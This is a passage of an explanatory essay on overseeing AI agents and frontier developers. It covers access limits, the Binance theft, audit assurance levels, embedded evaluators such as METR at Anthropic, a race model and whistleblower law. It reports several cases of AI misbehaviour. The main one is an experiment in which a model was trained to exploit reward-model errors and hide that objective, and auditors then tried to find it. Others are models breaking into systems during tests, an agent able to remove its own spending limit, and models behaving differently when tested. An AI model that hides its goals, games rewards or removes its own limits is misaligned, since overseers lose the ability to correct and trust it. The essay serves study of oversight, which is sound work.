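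Suppose the limits take three hours of the owner's time a week and she values her time at $40 an hour. They then cost her $6,240 a year and reduce the most she could lose in a weekend by $194,000. Counting only that loss and her time, the limits pay for themselves if they prevent such a loss at least once every 31 years.

These figures are invented. She can't know how often such a loss would occur, but she sees the cost of the limits every week. After two good years, the limits will have cost her more than $12,000 and prevented nothing she can point to, so she'll be tempted to relax them. This is the gradual extension of authority that Rost describes.

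### What combined records reveal

Broad access to data can be a problem even if the agent can't change anything. Suppose the bakery's accounts show total wages of $41,000 in March and $37,800 in April. The staff rota shows that one baker left at the end of March and that everyone else worked the same hours. The baker must have earned $3,200 a month, although neither record lists anyone's pay. Saltzer and Schroeder noted a similar problem with databases that give out averages but withhold the individual entries, since a user may be able to work out the entries from the averages.

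A person with both records could do the same subtraction, but few people would think of it or take the trouble. An agent can try many more combinations. Three collections of records form three pairs, while twelve form 66. Most pairs reveal nothing interesting, but an engineer who gives an agent access to a twelfth collection also gives it eleven new pairs, and probably hasn't considered them all.

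Ordinary permissions apply to one collection at a time, so they don't prevent this. A shift manager may be allowed to see both the rota and the wage totals, but not what the baker earned. If she asks the agent, should it tell her? Booth and colleagues leave open how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a given user may see the result. The law doesn't fill this gap either. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act does not adequately protect personal data when agents work across people's private and professional lives.

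Broad access also widens the information gap. No one at the bakery has read all twelve collections, so no one there can tell what the agent might have inferred from them. Withholding records from the agent narrows the gap without requiring the owner to read more.

### Standards and practice in 2026

NIST considers many of the technical foundations ready. For example, companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens. Booth and colleagues' paper, published in February 2026, focuses on how to apply such standards to agents. One of its questions is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence",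 instead of "AI". Comments were still open there in November. By then, NIST had published a summary of the responses but not its planned practical guide.

Many companies give agents broad access and long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get them working. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents until the secure method is also the easy one. Saltzer and Schroeder already advised making secure methods easy to use in 1975, so better standards alone probably won't change what people do.

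Companies that build frontier models also leave safeguards out. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models inside AI companies. Chan was speaking to reporters and gave no figures, so his remark doesn't establish how common the problem is, but two companies have confirmed particular cases. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said that Claude models were running without the safety monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests.

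Developers can have a good reason to turn some safeguards off. For example, a filter that blocks hacking would prevent testers from accurately measuring how well a model can hack. Testers can remove the filter and still keep the model on a network with no connection to the outside world. With fewer restrictions on the model's behaviour, they depend more on the limits on its access, so those limits need to be stricter during the test than in ordinary use.

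### The Binance theft

In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that on October 20, nine days before the theft, the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Least privilege helps in cases like this, where the tool isn't pursuing any aim of its own, because it limits what a tool can do no matter who is directing it.

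It is less clear how much the AI tool contributed. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, told the newspaper that the tool was the only new element and that none of the steps required an AI model. He said the attackers used ordinary weaknesses, including an overly broad permission to deploy software. If he is right, the theft is stronger evidence that broad permissions are dangerous than that AI poses a particular danger of its own.

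EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said the company had loosened some permissions during its push to adopt AI that year. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), she thought the theft might be linked to excessive access granted when Binance introduced its internal AI tools, but the final technical cause was not yet known. If she is right, the AI push did harm mainly by making people more willing to grant access.

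Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers. The company now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require. EconoTimes notes that keeping departments separate had already guided Binance's security since an earlier breach in 2019. A large company with seven years of practice and a strong financial reason to restrict access still loosened its rules when it wanted to adopt AI quickly.

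### When AI systems maintain the limits

Access limits are software, and software has flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and offered their principles as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit weaknesses to gain more. The capability gap weakens access limits less than it weakens human review, but access limits still depend on developers finding the important flaws before a more capable system does.

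An engineer also has to consider who can change the limits. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an engineer who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file must check whether he has permission now, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who is allowed to change them, and so on. The copy of the bakery's agent that maintains the web shop has no permission to make payments. But if the $3,000 limit is part of the code it maintains and its changes take effect automatically, it can remove the limit. The freelancer should put the limit somewhere the agent can't change it, such as in the settings at the bank.

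Limiting what agents can do is harder for a company whose agents do security work. Booth and colleagues list agents that take security actions, and agents that develop and deploy software, among the likely uses. Such agents' jobs may require them to change other programs' access. The company can separate duties by having an agent propose changes and someone else approve them, but the approver faces the same gaps in knowledge and resources as any other overseer.

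Keeping the essential software small makes the approver's job easier. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms simple enough for people to inspect line by line. If the code that enforces the payment limit is 200 lines long, the freelancer can read all of it in an afternoon. A large company can't do this for every permission in thousands of programs, but it could reserve a small core for people to control, including the software that grants permissions, the log and the means of revoking access. Changes to that core would take longer, even when urgent. If someone discovers a flaw in it, an AI agent might write a repair within minutes, and the company would have to choose between installing the repair unread and leaving the flaw open until someone has read it.

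## Outside audits and evaluators inside companies

A company deciding whether to install a repair no one has read or leave a known flaw open is judging its own product, usually in private and often under pressure to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices that uses information the public can't see. The paper calls for audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

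The engineers who trained a model will usually know it better than any outside auditor. But an auditor has no stake in the model's launch and can vouch for evidence that the company has good reason to keep secret. A bakery owner who uses an AI agent can't visit the company that developed it, so an auditor's published conclusion may be the best information she will get.

An auditor faces two information gaps. The company knows which models it runs, how it trained them and what has gone wrong with them, and the auditor has to find this out. A system's behaviour may also depend on things that neither of them knows. An open and honest company can close only the first gap. Suppose its systems contain ten serious faults, and the auditor can examine systems that contain eight of them. If her tests catch half of those eight, she finds four. With access to every system, she would find five. With perfect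 tests but no extra access, she would find eight.

### An audit from start to finish

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, the company may run internal versions with wider permissions than its public product. If it has 20 systems, one of them dangerous, and the auditor examines five at random, she has a one in four chance of including the dangerous one. If the company picks the five, it may leave that one out. A system can also be safe in a chat window but unsafe once other software lets it take many steps in a row. A company that guards its public product well may still protect its stored models badly, and a thief who copied a model could run it without any of the safeguards.

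An auditor with "black-box" access can only send the model requests and read its outputs. "White-box" access also lets her examine the network's weights and internal activity, and "gray-box" access falls in between. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to switch off a system's safety filters to find out how much harm the model could do if the filters failed.

Companies worry that auditors will leak what they see, and attackers also target auditors. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. To lower the risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or use monitored laptops. The company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Engineers have tested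 equipment that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

The auditor runs tests that the company has not seen and repeats some of the company's tests to see whether she gets the same results. She also has to confirm that she is testing the model that customers use. One way is to compare statistical patterns in the tested model's answers with those in the answers customers get.

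Interviews show how staff make decisions in practice, which can differ from the written policy. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers talking to people more important than reading documents. Chiodo thinks auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none. AI tools have weakened this objection a little, since METR's investigators used them to get through transcripts that no person could have finished. But these tools can only search existing documents, and staff may know about decisions that nobody wrote down.

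The auditor then drafts her findings, and the company can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from any refusal of access that lacks a good reason, as financial auditors do. Findings can also lead a company to change its case. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

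The public may see only a summary, while the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full version.

Finally, an audit's conclusion becomes less reliable over time, because the company might change the model, give it a new tool or relax a filter as soon as the week after the auditor leaves. If there is a 5% chance each week of a change that would overturn the conclusion, the chance that it still holds after 13 weeks is 0.95^13, or about 51%. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest full reviews of slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An audit report should also list the assumptions it depends on, so readers know when to stop relying on it.

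### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both end with "we found no serious problems", but the inspection is much stronger evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What she still can't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
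| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Concealment, undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, records, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas she did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
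| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about | Several million a year |

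The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if companies and governments immediately began investing heavily.

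One thing auditors lack is a reliable way to account for a company's computing power. If a company's chips can do 100 units of work a month and its disclosed projects use 92, the other eight units might be idle time or an undisclosed training run. An auditor can tell which only if she can trust the records of what every chip did, and a company that wanted to hide a run would have a reason to alter them.

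The most important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Below AAL-3, the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving her. This is reasonable for the developers in the argument that capable systems outgrow their developers. They are well-intentioned and would fail through negligence, haste or ignorance. AAL-2 should catch much of the negligence.

Problems that the company itself doesn't know about are harder for an auditor to find. Brundage and colleagues say that the best available alignment techniques may have weaknesses nobody in the industry knows about, and that an auditor may miss them even at AAL-3. The four levels mainly describe how close the auditor comes to knowing what the company knows. An excellent auditor and a completely honest company could still share a mistaken belief about a model.

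### The search for a planted objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether auditors could close the second gap. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who knew neither the objective nor the training method to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when the high rating is a mistake. Reward models are the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong in the dish. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of tricks. The researchers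 also trained it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams investigated. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included looking for concepts in the network's internal activity, provoking revealing behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not find the objective.

The result fits the idea that deeper access helps, but there were only four teams. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one in four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of seeing inside the model from the effect of seeing its training data, which contained documents describing the supposed errors. A real developer's data might contain no such clue. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a real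 auditor has to decide when to stop looking.

In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and pooling findings from many parallel investigations raised that to 42%. Better tools, such as Anthropic's method of translating internal activity into words, may also make up for some missing access. But researchers planted this objective, and nobody knows whether one that emerged by accident would be easier or harder to find.

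The fourth team had roughly the access that an AAL-1 auditor gets. If its failure is typical, an auditor at that level could do everything the level requires and still pass a model with a hidden objective.

Models may also treat auditors differently from ordinary users, as Transluce's study of user identity suggests. Krywko reports that Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking, but that Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced that reviewing random interactions is enough, because it doesn't let people anticipate new problems. Records of ordinary use are the best evidence of how a model behaves today, but auditors can't tell from the bakery's past payments what the agent would do if it got access to the savings account. They have to create that situation to find out, and the model may then detect that it is being tested.

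### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a fault may still not report it. If an AAL-1 audit earns $500,000 and a harsh report lowers the chance of another contract next year from 90% to 40%, writing that report costs the auditor $250,000 in expected fees. Auditors avoid this loss if someone other than the audited company assigns them and pays them the same whatever they write.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. The state required many factories to have their pollution audited every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a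 fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team remeasured pollution at some plants to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that reduction would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old system.

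The plants were randomly assigned, so this is strong evidence that the reforms worked in Gujarat. It doesn't show which reform mattered most, since the same plants got all of them. So paying AI auditors from a central pool without checking their work might achieve much less.

The results also depended on conditions that AI auditing mostly lacks. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no comparable instrument for a model's tendency to deceive, and no agreed limit. Factories also had reason to fear the regulator once it had accurate readings. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a pool of auditors, whereas only a few companies build frontier models and few organisations can examine them in depth. Assigning auditors at random would therefore change little. The experiment shows how to get auditors to report honestly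 what they can measure, but not how to audit properties that nobody can measure yet.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at AAL-3 and above to be funded by someone other than the company they audit. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it does accept free computing credits from companies for its investigations. In August 2026, it reported commitments of around $71 million from other funders over six months.

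An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on a company for access. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies couldn't veto the report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes concessions METR made to keep good working relationships. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR pushed back on redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

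Companies' right to leave quietly can make published results look better than they should. If a company drops out when its results are bad, readers see only the results of those that stayed. A reader commented below the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions and says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

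### From visits to a desk in the office

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

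Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The comparison works for the information gap, because someone who works in the building can follow a problem for months and learn whom to ask about it. But bank supervisors act for a government and have legal powers over the bank, while Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

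Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work on these terms. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and desks, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic aimed to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

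METR had already begun its work at Anthropic in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews over more than eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. That is almost 140 working days of staff time, compared with 18 for METR's Hugging Face investigation.

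From the longer stay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was a combined benchmark score, which METR estimated had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, or 1.4 times when the analysis included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An outsider with only Anthropic's published scores could have estimated the benchmark trend, but would have had little basis for judging how much AI contributed to it.

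METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe from automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed about the risk but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Outside opinions are most valuable for judgements like this, because a company has an incentive to decide that it has not reached a threshold.

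Outsiders have also found faults in a developer's safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and had found gaps. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system in which probes, a reviewing model and investigative agents pass suspicious cases to people. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The sequence suggests that such tests are useful even to a company with a large safety team, though OpenAI had been expanding its monitoring since the Hugging Face incident and might have made some of the changes anyway.

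### What evaluators may publish

METR's terms have improved over time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto findings.

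Anthropic can still require redactions. Krywko reports that Amodei reserved the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but said Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. According to EconoTimes, the categories are fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That objection is too sweeping, because full publication of a report on a model's security could tell criminals where to attack, and no company would let in evaluators who might publish its trade secrets. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and her warning has held up better than Chiodo's objection.

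In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

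Under these terms, readers learn that METR had further evidence, roughly what some of it concerned, and that it mattered, which they would not learn from a silent redaction. But they can't check whether METR interpreted it well. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a more serious limitation, since other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

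In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked for METR's full report on Anthropic. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's work in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. In a reply of the same title, Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11.

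Byrne's second request is harder to refuse, because White argued that the information could accelerate other developers, and a confidential copy would not reach them unless someone leaked it. Brundage and colleagues propose that regulators see unredacted reports in some cases, and suggest independent mediation when auditors and companies disagree about access. An independent person could also settle disputes about redactions, so that the company would no longer judge its own claims to secrecy.

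### Capture and the shortage of experts

The daily contact that makes embedded evaluators well informed could also make them less critical. Krywko reports that Chiodo pictures auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy staff drinks on Friday nights and come to see the people they audit as friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Evidence from banking supports their concern. A 2009 report commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. These supervisors worked for a public institution and had legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

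Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic even before its staff start working inside the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office is in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

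METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold and announced how much Anthropic had redacted, which is some evidence against capture. The evidence is limited because they agreed on the more important question of whether the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when embedded evaluators conclude that a profitable model is too dangerous to keep running, which is when friendship and the fear of losing access would influence them most.

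It would help if auditors disclosed their financial ties and people waited for a period before moving between a company and its auditor, as Brundage and colleagues propose. An evaluation organisation could also move its staff to a different company every year or two, though they would lose some of the knowledge that comes from a long stay. Social ties are harder to regulate because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked or studied with people at the companies.

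Chiodo thinks the shortage of experts also limits what auditors can cover, because an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team and can't audit the roles it lacks. A team of six can't meet this standard at a company with thousands of employees. The standard may be stricter than necessary, since an auditor who repeats a test or checks a log doesn't need all the skills of the engineer who built the system. But judging whether a new training method could teach a model to hide its mistakes may take as much skill as designing the method. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists from several organisations, which would use scarce experts more efficiently but wouldn't increase their number.

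Experts who use different methods may also produce results that cannot be compared. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised this problem in October, EconoTimes reports, and said that repeating a test may require access to the model's internal values. She also warned that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the whole agent is more realistic but expensive.

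### Checking claims or gathering evidence

Even a large and fully independent team would have to decide what to look for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and publish the results. Many of the principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

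In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra doubts that this is the right place to begin. She took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She thinks the greatest need is for much more concrete evidence, gathered by investigators who form their own hypotheses and test them as scientists do.

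For example, suppose the company behind the bakery's agent claims that its "monitoring is effective". An auditor can't check this without deciding what "effective" means. If the company instead claimed that the monitor catches at least 95% of fraudulent payments in a specified set of tests, she could run the tests and count. Apollo Research's method would therefore encourage companies to make precise claims. But an auditor who checked only the claim about payments might never learn that the agent gives customers' addresses to suppliers, because the company has made no claim about that. An open-ended investigation could find this, though it gives the company no definite standard to meet. Embedded evaluators stay long enough to check specific claims and also look for problems the claims don't cover.

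Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies can copy what works and outside scientists can form their own views. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible. Six weeks after her essay appeared, METR had to withhold most of its best evidence about Anthropic, so readers had to trust METR's judgement more than Cotra had wanted.

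Even with better evidence, the company would still decide whether to act on it. A bank that ignores its supervisors can face a legal order. METR can publish its view that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold, but it can't require Anthropic to respond. Audit laws could change that. Without them, an embedded evaluator who notices a serious problem has to persuade the company to fix it, or tell the public as much as the redactions allow.

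## What one company or one employee cannot do alone

Suppose an embedded evaluator persuades a company to fix a problem, and the fix delays its next model by three months. Meanwhile, customers who want the most capable model can buy one from a competitor, whose model may have the same problem because the competitor may not have looked for it. Constraining one system well makes that system safer, but the danger to the public also depends on the least careful developer.

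### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

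A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety, but when μ is small, a team can win mainly by taking risks.

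Suppose two teams are at full safety, with μ = 2 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, or half a percentage point, which is worth 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 1/2, also 0.005. The gain only equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety, and the risk of disaster stays at zero.

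With five teams, the same cut gains as much as before but loses only 0.01 × 1/5, or 0.002, because a team's safety level matters only if that team wins. All five keep cutting until s = 0.4, where the gain has also fallen to 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002. The risk of disaster is then 60%. In general, n teams settle on s = μ/(en), or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous still. With the same values of μ and e, the model gives these risks of disaster:

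| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes larger risks to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead has a safety level of 0.1 and therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

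Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough to be careful. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. In the five-team race where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, halving e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%. One way to reduce enmity might be a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share very large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studied this idea using the same model.

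In the model, one careful developer can also achieve little alone. If one of the five teams insists on full safety while the others stay at a safety level of 0.4, that team's chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, and the risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%.

These figures depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single race with a single winner, that only the winner's safety matters, and that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. They also assume that teams choose only once, all dislike one another equally, and cannot make binding agreements. Real companies release many models, learn from one another's accidents, and can sell safety to customers who want it. So the percentages aren't forecasts, but the reason teams cut more safety when there are more of them doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

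Later research supports parts of the model and complicates others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This fits how weak teams behave in the model, though players risk far less in a game than a company does. The model's finding about knowing a rival's position may not hold in a long race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. Knowing a rival's position shows a team how much safety it has to give up in a single race, but over many rounds it can also show whether the rival is keeping to a shared pace.

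*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a competitor's own interests. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes an opposing force, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that recruits can see and that barely slow development. It is less likely to persuade a company to delay a profitable model by months, and Amodei grants that commercial pressure towards less safety is very real.

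### What an engineer can refuse, report or publish

An engineer at one of these companies can refuse to work on a model she thinks is unsafe, but her manager can usually give the work to a colleague or, increasingly, to an AI agent. Her refusal matters more when the company's rules require her signature for a release. It will matter less as agents take over more of the research, because the company will depend on fewer people.

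She can also report what she knows, but ordinary American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report violations of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, as its main example. He risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

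California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Employees can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act.

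The protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds the billing system and sees evidence of a hidden fault has no protection under this provision. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. Second, the law protects reports to officials and managers, but not publication. An engineer who gives the same documents to a newspaper risks liability under her confidentiality agreement.

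Even a covered employee may struggle to show why she lost her job. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 is meant to ease this difficulty. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company has to prove it would have fired her anyway.

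Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The law also covers contractors, but it may not protect people who report a danger that doesn't breach the Act. The US Congress has considered similar protection for AI workers but has not passed it.

### Leaving or staying

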